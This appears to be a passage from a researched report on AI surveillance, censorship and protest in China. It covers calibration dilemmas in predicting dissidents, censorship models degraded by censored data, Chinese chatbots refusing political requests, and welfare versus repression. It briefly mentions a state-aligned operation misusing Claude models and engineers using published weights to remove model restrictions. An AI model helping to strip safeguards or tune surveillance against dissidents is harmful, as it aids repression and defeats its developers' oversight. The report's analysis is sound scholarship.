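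The study's data end in 2020, and the technology has since advanced. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes Hong Kong's plans for an AI-powered "City Brain". It also describes an intelligence operation, apparently aligned with the Chinese government, that misused Anthropic's Claude models. The *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that the group Tibet Watch found, from police tenders, that authorities had deployed drone fleets across Tibet for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest. These reports are evidence that the government is adopting newer tools, but not that protest has fallen as a result.

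### Why protest counts are hard to read

The results of any study of this kind depend on how accurately it records unrest. Only about a quarter of the GDELT incidents were protests. The rest were demands, such as for material aid or a change of leaders, and threats, such as to boycott. GDELT also relies on news reports, and the Chinese state controls the country's media. If officials in the prefectures with the most AI also became better at keeping unrest out of the news, AI would appear to reduce unrest even if it had no effect.

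Beraja and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that censorship explains the whole result, at least for the years before 2021. Earlier research found that censors generally left reports of local unrest alone, and some scholars think Beijing finds such reports useful for monitoring local officials. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, although censors presumably care more about some of these than others. The totals also matched counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

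Freedom House, an American organization that promotes democracy, keeps a more detailed record. Since June 2022, its China Dissent Monitor has collected cases from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, using a machine-learning program to help find them. It focuses on public gatherings. *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 11* reports 5,343 events in 2025, compared with about 1,300 incidents a year in GDELT, which also counts demands and threats. Protest may have become more common in the meantime, but so large a gap suggests that the news misses most of it.

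The number of recorded dissent events in China rose 44 percent in 2025, from 3,704 in 2024. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 10* noted that the third quarter of 2025 was the sixth consecutive quarter of year-over-year growth. Skeptics at PRIO had such increases in mind when they argued in June 2026 that surveillance had not stopped dissent from growing.

The count has since fallen sharply. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) reports 846 events for the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year before. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, puts the monitor's third-quarter figure at 948, a fall of 33 percent.

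Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the 2026 drop. In February 2026, China's internet regulator ordered social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half compared with the year before the order. Freedom House had already found, before the order, that two-thirds of 2,970 sampled Douyin posts about protests had disappeared. Posts about Beijing or Xinjiang, or showing police using force, disappeared most often. The 2026 drop is therefore weak evidence that surveillance reduces dissent.

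The earlier rise is equally weak evidence that surveillance was failing, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without it. Suppose that in an ordinary year 1,000 groups of people have a serious grievance and 10 percent of them protest, which makes 100 protests. The government then installs cameras that cut the share to 7 percent, but in the same year a slump doubles the number of aggrieved groups to 2,000. There are now 140 protests. An outside observer sees a rise of 40 percent, although without the cameras there would have been 200. (These numbers are invented.)

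Grievances in China seem to have multiplied. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, the monitor counted 60 percent more protests over unpaid wages than in the same period a year earlier. Protests by small businesses rose from 12 in the first half of 2023 to 81 in the first half of 2026, a record despite heavier censorship. Many involved suppliers whom factories had not paid, or shopkeepers who wanted lower rents because business was poor.

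A count also gives all protests equal weight, though a government may care much more about some than others. Freedom House found evidence of repression, such as arrests or a police response, in 48 percent of small-business protests since January 2025. The authorities may tolerate unpaid suppliers gathering outside a factory while watching closely for anyone who tries to unite protesters from different cities. If surveillance stops people from building such a movement, the count will leave out the protests that would have mattered most to the regime.

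Surveillance is probably less effective against protests that start in sudden anger. In June 2026, animal rights activists in Chongqing learned that a local man had been adopting cats and dogs in order to kill them. Dozens of people protested, then many more gathered outside his apartment building. Police detained some of them on the first day, which drew even more people. The crowds returned for four days, until the authorities cleared them in a crackdown. The monitor has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which the suffering of one person, or here of animals, brought out hundreds of people. These protests often have no organizer for police to stop on the way, and the usual police response can make the crowd grow.

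### Whether deterrence lasts

Deterrence depends on people's beliefs about the risk, and those beliefs can change with experience. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan test whether they do, using two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with two national social surveys. The overlap let them compare people's behavior as surveillance arrived without running their own experiment.

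New surveillance made people considerably more compliant at first, but the effect then shrank, and strengthening the surveillance did not restore it. Chen and Zhan attribute this to people getting used to cameras and lowering their estimate of the risk. Someone who breaks a minor rule in front of a camera several times without hearing from the police will probably worry less the next time.

This may be compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which found that police departments' accumulated AI purchases kept unrest down. Chen and Zhan studied everyday compliance, and a person who has stopped worrying about small infractions may still be afraid to join a demonstration. Police can also still find people after the public has stopped noticing the cameras. If both studies are right, the lasting effect of surveillance may come mostly from identifying and stopping particular people, while much of the public's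 general nervousness wears off. *AI-tocracy* cannot test this because it adds up all past purchases, so a system bought five years earlier counts the same as a new one.

### Whether surveillance costs the regime support

A government that relies on surveillance might lose some of the goodwill it gains from good services, but surveys have generally found that Chinese citizens support state surveillance, particularly when officials present it as a way to prevent crime or disease. Their support may depend on what they think the surveillance is for, however, and their government does not advertise its political uses.

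Chen and Zhan ran two online experiments in China in the spring of 2023, each with more than 1,000 people. All participants read about the benefits of surveillance. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, some that the state uses it to repress dissidents, and some read both. Participants then said how much they supported cameras in public places, cameras in residential areas, smartphone location tracking, and monitoring of phone activity.

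Learning about political control reduced support for all four methods, especially the more intrusive ones. People still largely accepted cameras, but their support fell steeply when the monitoring moved to their phones, which they carry everywhere and cannot easily avoid. This could be a problem for the police, whose preferred tool in Chen and Zhan's interviews was phone location data. The participants were mostly internet users under 40, so older or rural people may feel differently.

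In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka gave 4,507 people in China information about eight digital surveillance and censorship practices, and studied their emotions as well as their opinions. They also held 50 long interviews in ten places. The information made people only slightly more angry, afraid or otherwise negative, but their positive feelings dropped markedly. Most of the loss of support for the government's digital policies was associated with this drop.

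People reacted more strongly to surveillance than to censorship, and most strongly when they thought the measures were aimed at them personally. Well-educated people between their late twenties and mid-thirties, especially those who followed foreign news or had been abroad, reacted most. Attitudes also worsened more when questions described a hypothetical situation than when they described real life. Guo and Kostka suggest that people may have been hiding their views about the actual government, or persuaded themselves that a system they cannot escape is acceptable.

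Neither experiment shows that surveillance has already reduced support for the government by much. Both gave participants information that officials hide and censors remove, so the results show what might happen if that information became widely known. Each experiment also measured attitudes within a single survey, and someone who becomes less supportive of phone monitoring is still unlikely to join a protest.

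Xu Xu, a political scientist who has compared digital with in-person surveillance in China, argues that digital surveillance does less damage to people's trust in one another and in the government because it intrudes less on their lives. People can more easily forget about software that tracks their location than about a neighbor who informs on them. The smaller loss of trust would be an advantage over the Stasi's methods, in addition to the savings on staff. But surveillance cannot deter people who don't notice it. A ruler who wants to deter dissent has to let people know that surveillance is taking place, and the experiments suggest that he will lose some support if they conclude that they are being watched personally.

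### When surveillance encourages protest

People do not always want to escape the government's attention. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a mathematical model in which the government must decide whether to repress its citizens without knowing how satisfied they are. Surveillance reveals both information about dissidents and how people judge their present circumstances.

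In the model, surveillance affects dissent in two opposite ways. It makes citizens afraid, because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. But it also makes protest a better way to draw the government's attention to a political or economic problem, because citizens know the government will notice. Access to public information helps citizens act together, even if they have no particular wish to. Their coordination distorts what the government learns, which leads it to repress less than it otherwise would. How well advanced surveillance works therefore depends partly on how much repression people expect.

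Nandong's argument is theoretical, but it fits some of what Chinese protesters do. 吳 reports that in October 2026 nine construction workers in Shantou, Guangdong province, climbed onto the roof of an apartment building to demand their unpaid wages. They presumably wanted as many people as possible to see them, including officials who could pressure their employer, so more cameras would not necessarily discourage a protest like that.

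The model may also help explain why a government would censor as well as watch. In the model, surveillance encourages dissent only when citizens have public information that lets them coordinate. If censors remove news of other protests, people still have reason to fear surveillance but find it harder to act together. China's government both censors and watches, so surveillance may encourage dissent less there than in an autocracy with good surveillance and a freer press.

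## Prediction errors and spoiled data in repressive states

Surveillance and censorship also affect what a government knows about its own people. A ruler who punishes criticism hears less of it and may misjudge how much trouble he is in. Some writers expect AI to solve this old problem of autocracy. Others think that AI makes too many mistakes to solve it, or that repression spoils the data AI would need.

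### What rulers don't know

Preference falsification, the hiding of political views out of fear, misleads rulers as well as pollsters. The economist Timur Kuran used it to explain why revolutions surprise governments. People who are privately angry often wait to see how many others protest before joining.

Imagine 100 unhappy people in a square. One will protest alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to someone who will join only after 99 others have. The first person's protest brings out the second, then the third, until all 100 are protesting. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first protests alone and everyone else stays quiet. The two crowds are almost equally unhappy and look identical beforehand, so the ruler can't tell which one he is facing.

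*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) gives East Germany before the fall of the Berlin Wall and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as examples of hidden public anger that surprised rulers. To avoid such surprises, autocracies set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read, so that they can learn what the public thinks without the public learning it too. They also depend on local officials for information, but these officials like to report good news.

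Harari's argument that AI favors autocracies implies that AI could end this ignorance. Software can read every post, purchase and train ticket, so the state does not have to ask citizens for their opinions or officials for their reports. But the software still has to identify correctly who is dangerous, and people who know that it monitors them may change what they write.

### The calibration dilemma

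Software that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough to act on. With a lower threshold, police catch more real opponents but also flag more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better engineering cannot remove it.

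The choice is especially hard because real opponents are rare. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are organizing protests. With a low threshold, the software catches 99 percent of the organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. With a high threshold, it catches half the organizers and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
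| Organizers caught | 99 | 50 |
| Organizers missed | 1 | 50 |
| Innocent people flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Organizers as a share of everyone flagged | just under 1% | 33% |

The low threshold gives police a list of about 10,100 people, nearly all of them innocent, even though the software classifies 99 percent of the population correctly. The high threshold gives them a list of only 150 people but omits half of the organizers. The share of innocent people on the list grows as opponents become rarer. If the city had only ten organizers, as in an example from Anastasopoulos and Lian, the low threshold would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every organizer it caught.

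Better software might make this problem less severe. If it caught 99 percent of organizers and wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of everyone else, its list would have 199 names, about half of them organizers. Police would still have to choose a threshold, but the choice would matter much less.

The argument therefore depends on error rates staying high. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to, mainly because people adapt. Once people learn which words or routes attract attention, they use coded language or leave their phones at home, and software trained on last month's behavior predicts this month's poorly. Local officials may also distort the data, and companies that sell surveillance systems have an incentive to overstate how well the systems work.

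The consequences of false alarms also depend on what police do with the list. If an officer needs an hour to look into each name, five officers could work through 10,100 names in about a year, and a city of a million could easily spare five officers. The work would pile up if the software produced a new list every week. Detaining everyone on the list would be quick, but it would give thousands of innocent people and their families a grievance.

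Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps police when they already have a suspect, because matching a face to a photograph on file is much easier than picking future troublemakers out of millions of strangers. Facial recognition mostly does the easier task, so their argument is compatible with the evidence that police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest in China.

### How much of the zero-COVID reversal concerned AI

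Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma produces "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people resist and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is China's zero-COVID policy. The color of the Health Code on people's phones (green, yellow or red) could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people received a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from traveling to protest.

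That October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns, and some made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words and gave the White Paper protests their name. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, and officials started to emphasize that the virus had weakened. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened.

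Very little of this involved errors by AI. Officials ordered the lockdowns that made people angriest, which covered whole neighborhoods and cities. The Henan red codes stopped the people officials wanted to stop, so they were not false alarms. The government had other reasons to change course, including a strained economy. The people whom the Health Code wrongly sent into quarantine are a better example of the dilemma, but they were a small part of what happened.

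In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan offers a simpler explanation, which is that people protested because lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. She doubts that surveillance would cause the same reaction if its mistakes harmed only a small minority.

The White Paper protests show that a government can watch and censor a great deal without foreseeing a crisis, or at least without preventing it. Carrozza and colleagues note that the movement had been growing for months before the protests. The detentions afterward suggest that the authorities were better at finding protesters than at predicting the protests.

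AI played a more direct part in Iran. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. Women continued to defy the code, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the country's largest protests since 1979. The cameras had not deterred the uprising, and the government did not need them to survive it. It survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000 of them, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

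### Training a censor on censored speech

The calibration dilemma would exist even if the data were perfect. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025) that repression also damages the data. He calls this the **authoritarian data problem**. Censorship software learns from examples of acceptable and forbidden posts, so it has less to learn from when people are afraid to write forbidden ones.

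Yang tested this idea with an experiment whose results first circulated in 2023. According to Farrell, Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, using a model from a Chinese social media company that he did not name. The experiment could therefore come close to the methods of actual censors.

The AI became less accurate at censorship as earlier censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell more during political crises, when the government most needs it. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who has worked with Yang, explains in the interview with Truex that people in a crisis suddenly say things they had been keeping to themselves, which the AI has not learned to recognize.

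Giving the software more Chinese data barely helped, because the additional posts had the same gap as the original ones. If a million posts don't contain a certain phrase because people are afraid to use it, ten million posts from the same platform will probably contain few examples.

Posts from Twitter helped much more. Chinese speakers there discussed similar subjects without the same censorship, so their posts contained the kind of language missing from Weibo. China's censors could thus benefit from free speech in other countries. This weakens Harari's argument that an autocracy gains an advantage by pooling the data of a billion people, since a smaller amount of uncensored data may be more useful for this purpose.

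Foreign data has limits too. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people in China criticize the government with puns, similar-sounding words and cultural references that are less common on Western platforms. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that they don't give censors examples of coded speech.

Censors can nevertheless learn quickly. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the exchange surged on Chinese social media before the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user found that even a private joke about "immortality" never reached the colleague he had sent it to. A new subject may escape censorship for a few hours, but that delay matters more for a call to protest than for a joke.

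Yang's experiment measures how well software finds forbidden posts, which is only part of the ruler's information problem. Officials can still learn from a post that censors miss. The experiment also cannot show that inaccurate censorship makes a government more likely to fall. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and for most of that time it had much less information than it has now.

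The same shortage of free speech affects AI in democracies. Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so developers elsewhere who want Chinese text must rely heavily on an internet that the government controls. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media can shape models' answers by entering their training data. Censorship may therefore make a government's own software worse while spreading its views abroad.

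### When nobody can correct the software

In *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue more broadly that every political system is a way of trying policies and finding out whether they worked. Democracies learn from elections, newspapers and opposition parties, though imperfectly. Autocracies have fewer ways to learn, so their leaders will be tempted to rely on machine learning. But those leaders also choose what the software looks for and how to interpret its results, so the results may reflect their own prejudices.

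For example, suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but police send 60 percent of their patrols to the first because they distrust the people who live there. They arrest six dissidents in the first district and four in the second. Software trained on those arrests recommends sending 60 percent of patrols to the first district, and the next year's arrests are six and four again. The data seem to confirm the original prejudice, and nothing in them reveals the mistake. (These numbers are invented.)

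This happens in democracies too, where police have used similar software. Farrell and colleagues argue that people there have a better chance of exposing the bias, because they can protest, complain to the press or vote. In an autocracy, people the software harms may be afraid to speak, and officials who share its bias have no reason to look for it.

They also worry that automated censorship will remove useful complaints. In the early 2010s, researchers found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online and concentrated on removing posts that could lead to collective action. If software deletes complaints as soon as they appear, leaders may be slower to notice corruption and bad policies.

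Farrell later described the article's boldest arguments as "plausibility claims" and presented Yang's experiment as the first real test of a similar idea. Yang's results support the claim that repression makes AI less accurate, but they don't show that leaders act on the errors or that the errors grow from year to year, as a spiral would require. A ruler might also distrust his software and keep using informants and secret polls.

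### What Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss

Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing one to the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested the effect by asking four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The models were released between 2023 and early 2025.

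When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

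The Chinese models could have refused because they learned from censored text or because their developers had restricted them. Pan and Xu's results suggest that training data were not the whole explanation. Censored training data alone should have left the models far more willing to answer in English, but switching languages made much less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the government's rules took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals.

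Newer models still have such restrictions. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that each group of four models refused.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
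|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests that involved organizing other people, compared with 33 percent of those that only expressed an opinion. They often refused to help organize support for the government, too. When the requests were in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often deflected requests, for instance by recommending official channels, instead of refusing outright.

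Liu and colleagues think that this kind of control can leave the ruler less well informed. The Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone, although such criticism could reveal problems leaders would want to know about. However, the company that runs a chatbot can record a question even if the chatbot refuses to answer it. The government would lose information mainly if refusals led users to stop asking.

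Refusals could also hinder officials who use the same models. Roberts says DeepSeek sometimes refused to answer or made mistakes when she used it to analyze Chinese legal documents. But a government doesn't have to give its analysts the public version. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and engineers can use them to remove some restrictions. The chatbot tests are therefore good evidence of what citizens can learn from AI, but much weaker evidence of what rulers can.

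### Whether autocrats can get around these problems

An autocrat may not mind false alarms. According to Pan, Chinese officials have such strong reasons to avoid missing a threat that they will accept many false positives, even if that means mass internment. In the invented city, the low threshold wrongly flags only 1 percent of the population, and the rest may notice only that there is less street crime. China's record supports this reply, because the government has accepted the consequences of repressing minorities but abandoned zero-COVID after the policy had made life worse for almost everyone. Roberts adds that more accurate surveillance could strengthen the system by reducing backlash.

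Police can also reduce false alarms by checking each flagged person again. Suppose a second AI system examines the 10,100 people on the long list and keeps 90 percent of the organizers and 1 percent of the others. The list shrinks to about 189 people, 89 of them organizers. Using the high threshold alone produced about as many false alarms but caught only 50 organizers, so adding a second check works much better.

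This works only if the two systems make different mistakes. If the first flagged a man because his phone was often near an organizer's home, and the second uses the same location record, it may flag him for the same reason. If the second system cleared only half of the innocent people, about 5,000 would remain on the list.

Censors appear to check cases twice, usually with people doing the second check. Law reports that AI makes the first pass through Chinese social media and human reviewers decide ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about Chinese surveillance systems sold abroad also describe analysts who review the software's alerts and adjust its sensitivity. This takes a lot of labor. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* cites a count of more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022. Language models could make the second check far cheaper, but their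 accuracy at identifying real organizers is unknown.

Another reply is that governments don't need to rely on what people say. People can easily praise the president online without meaning it, but it is harder to hide a train journey or a payment to another activist. The Chinese police officers whom Chen and Zhan interviewed preferred location data, partly because they found it accurate. This is some evidence that such data help police follow people they already suspect, but much weaker evidence that the data reveal hidden discontent. A loyal worker and an angry one may take the same bus to the same factory every day until one of them joins a protest. People who expect the police to track them can also leave their phones at home or pay in cash.

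Newer language models may need far fewer examples of forbidden speech than older censorship software, which had to be trained on posts that people had labeled. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text and can follow written instructions. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset for training a language model to find sensitive content. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, called it "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use such models for repression.

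Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence that this could work. They gave four Chinese models the same requests in Chinese, but asked them to judge how much each request could help people organize, without training them for the task. Three models classified all the requests and correctly recognized criticism that didn't organize anyone 95 percent of the time. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organizing in China, so its restrictions interfered with work that a censor might want it to do.

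These models could evidently detect distinctions that did not affect their refusals, so a lack of labeled examples is probably a smaller obstacle for them than it was for the software in Yang's experiment. But the researchers wrote the requests for the test, in plain language. Real dissidents use puns, and in 2022 they protested with blank paper. Yang found the largest errors during crises, when people started saying things they had not said before, and Liu and colleagues did not test the models under those conditions.

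## Responsiveness without elections in China

A government can also learn what people think by inviting them to complain. Chinese local governments run hotlines, web forums and "mayor's mailboxes", and they often fix the problems people report. If AI makes complaints easier to collect and sort, an autocracy without free elections might serve its citizens about as well as a democracy does. But information about citizens can help the police find the government's opponents.

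### Responsiveness and accountability

A city might repair every pothole within a week of a resident's call, yet jail a resident who organizes a petition about its road budget. Such a city is very responsive, but it lacks **accountability**, the power of citizens or courts to make officials answer for their acts and to remove or punish them. If a new mayor stopped fixing roads, residents could do little except call again.

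Chen, Pan and Xu point out in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) that officials may respond to the public out of kindness or because they happen to want the same thing. They are accountable only if someone can punish them when they don't respond.

Local officials in China answer only to the levels of government above them, and the central government chooses which public demands to address. *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) calls this arrangement "responsiveness without accountability". The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says the citizen request hotlines practice "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's term for consulting citizens without letting them choose between rival parties.

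Chinese citizens openly criticize low-ranking officials. *Call the mayor*, a 2017 article in *The Economist*, quotes one letter writer who called a civil-service examiner "despicable" over a bribery case and another who asked whether the money for road repairs had been lost to corruption. It also reports that the authorities often lock up people who petition against official injustice.

### Two predictions about a better-informed ruler

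One prediction is that an autocrat who learns much more about his citizens will adjust policy to their complaints. If he knows which clinics have run out of medicine, he can resupply them, and satisfied patients will cause him less trouble.

*Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2017) offers one reason for Chinese officials to respond to complaints even without elections. Complaints give the government useful information, but people write letters only if they think they have a reasonable chance of getting help. The government therefore has to solve enough problems to keep the letters coming.

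The political scientist Xu Xu (not the Xu who worked with Chen and Pan) is more pessimistic. He argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that once a ruler can identify his opponents, the ruler will repress them and spend less on everyone else.

Xu analyzes how a ruler chooses between repression and **co-optation**, which means winning support or acquiescence with benefits instead of force. Xu divides discontented citizens into radicals, who strongly oppose the regime and tend to organize protests, and moderates, who might join one. A successful protest needs both groups, so the ruler can prevent one by stopping the radicals or keeping the moderates content.

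Repressing people indiscriminately harms the economy and provokes a backlash. Buying off individual radicals is expensive, and neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain. This leaves the ruler to target repression at radicals or win over moderates with benefits for everyone, such as pensions and clinics.

A ruler can build clinics without knowing who opposes him, but he can't arrest radicals until he has found them. According to Xu, he switches to repression once he is likely enough to find them that repression becomes the cheaper way to prevent protest.

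This simplified example of the switch uses invented numbers. A welfare program costs the ruler 100 and reliably prevents a protest. Policing costs 20, but if the police miss the organizers, he loses another 200 to the protest.

| Chance that police find the organizers | Expected cost of policing | Cost of welfare | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 + 0.7 × 200 = 160 | 100 | Welfare |
| 60% | 20 + 0.4 × 200 = 100 | 100 | Neither |
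| 80% | 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 60 | 100 | Policing |

This ruler switches to repression when the chance passes 60 percent. If a protest would cost him 400 instead of 200, he would switch only when the chance passed 80 percent. A ruler who fears a catastrophic uprising may therefore keep paying for welfare even when his surveillance is fairly good.

Better surveillance can therefore hurt people who have never opposed the government, because the ruler no longer needs to keep them content. By the same logic, ordinary citizens benefit from the ruler's mistakes. If prediction software remains as unreliable as its critics expect, he will have to keep buying support. Xu limits the argument to stable autocracies that do not depend on oil or similar revenue.

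### Testing the prediction on the Golden Shield

Xu tested this argument on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafes and stations, and added software that searched websites for keywords. A second phase added street cameras.

Some places got the system before others, so Xu could use **difference-in-differences**, a method that compares the change over time in places that got a policy with the change in places that did not. If police budgets grow by 30 percent in counties with the system and by 20 percent in the rest, the method attributes the extra 10 percentage points to the system. It assumes that police budgets in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

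The spending data cover about 2,860 counties, the level of government below the prefecture, from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures for their work in completing the first phase. Xu took this to mean that counties in those prefectures had working systems by 2005 and that other counties did not.

Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more in the counties with completed systems. This may overstate the effect, since counties that were already stepping up repression may have hurried to complete them. A more conservative estimate, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, is 3.6 percent. Both figures include spending on ordinary crime but exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government paid.

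To measure repression more directly, Xu counted political prisoners, using records of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a database kept by an American congressional commission. Three waves of pilot projects, finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012, had brought the cameras to about 660 counties and city districts spread fairly evenly across China.

The cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county per year, when the average was 0.13. That is a large proportional increase but only about 60 people a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, because the database includes only prisoners known to human rights groups. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most active dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide.

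The most distinctive part of Xu's prediction concerns welfare spending, which rose more slowly where the surveillance system was in place. If the government had used surveillance mainly to improve policy, spending should have risen faster there. The table shows the estimated effect of the system's first phase on a county's annual spending.

| Type of spending | Effect, in millions of yuan |
|---|---|
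| Public security | +28.8 |
| Welfare | −30.7 |
| Agriculture | −9.9 |
| Education | −4.3 (could easily be chance) |

The minus signs mean slower growth than in other counties, not absolute cuts. The number of hospital beds also grew about 2 percent less in counties with cameras than elsewhere, but the numbers of schoolchildren and welfare centers showed no clear effect.

A simpler explanation is that the police used up money that counties would otherwise have spent on welfare. Xu replies that spending on benefits fell by about 60 percent more than security spending rose, so the police budget cannot account for the whole loss. But the benefits figure includes education. Without it, the difference is about 40 percent, and the loss in welfare alone almost equals the gain in security. Budget pressure is therefore harder to dismiss than Xu suggests. Xu also cannot rule out that officials shifted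 some money to benefits aimed at particular people.

China was expanding both surveillance and welfare nationwide. Xu's method removes changes common to all counties, so it can show that welfare grew more slowly in some counties than in others, but not that the country as a whole replaced welfare with repression.

The study also mostly predates modern AI. Its spending data end in 2007 and its prisoner data in 2017, so it mainly concerns databases, scanners and ordinary cameras. If facial recognition makes opponents easier to find, Xu's argument implies a stronger effect today, but these data cannot be used to test this.

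Governments can identify opponents with methods much cruder than AI. Xu gives the example of Venezuela, where in 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed the list throughout the bureaucracy. Researchers later found that the people on the list lost about 5 percent of their earnings.

### Whether officials answer letters

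Experiments in which researchers posed as citizens and wrote to Chinese officials support the first prediction. In 2012 and 2013, Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 letters to mayors' mailboxes in China's prefectures. The supposed writers included unemployed people, a migrant worker, a recent graduate and an entrepreneur, and they asked about topics such as poverty relief, the minimum wage and business taxes.

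Officials gave helpful replies to 43 percent of the letters. In similar experiments, response rates were 78 percent for American election officials, 42 percent for American state legislators asked about unemployment, 33 percent for Italian local bureaucrats and 22 percent for South African councillors. The comparison somewhat favors China, because a prefecture has a large bureaucracy to answer its mail, while an American state legislator has only a few staff. The questions also differed between countries.

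Prefectures with more labor protests and less farming answered more often. Prefectures with more revenue per person did not answer more often once Distelhorst and Hou controlled for the other factors. Officials replied to the migrant worker and the graduate at about the same rate (46 and 45 percent), so they were not simply courting the elite.

Chen and colleagues tested what makes officials answer requests. On the web forums of 2,103 counties, they posted a request from a man who, like his wife, had lost his job and wanted help getting *dibao*, China's basic income support. Some versions, chosen at random, included an additional sentence. China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* dates the responses to May 2014. The table gives approximate percentages.

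| What the man added | Any reply | Reply that anyone could read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 21 |
| He and others in his situation might do something together | 42 | 31 |
| He would report the problem to higher officials | 40 | 26 |
| He was a long-standing and loyal party member | 36 | 25 |

The effect of claiming party loyalty could be due to chance. The two threats clearly worked, which suggests that county officials worry about trouble from residents and from their superiors. Officials also replied publicly more often when threatened with collective action, and may have done so to show the man's neighbors that the government was paying attention.

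These experiments show that many officials will answer a simple question, but not that they will grant a welfare payment. Because the writers were fictitious, nobody can know whether the police would have visited a real man who threatened to organize his neighbors. The experiments also don't show that leaders change their policies after reading the mail.

### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing reorganized its 12345 hotline in 2019, partly on the model of the 311 lines in American cities. By December 2024, the hotline had 1,710 operators and received about 65,000 calls a day, according to *Beijing's 12345 Hotline* (Sukri, 2024).

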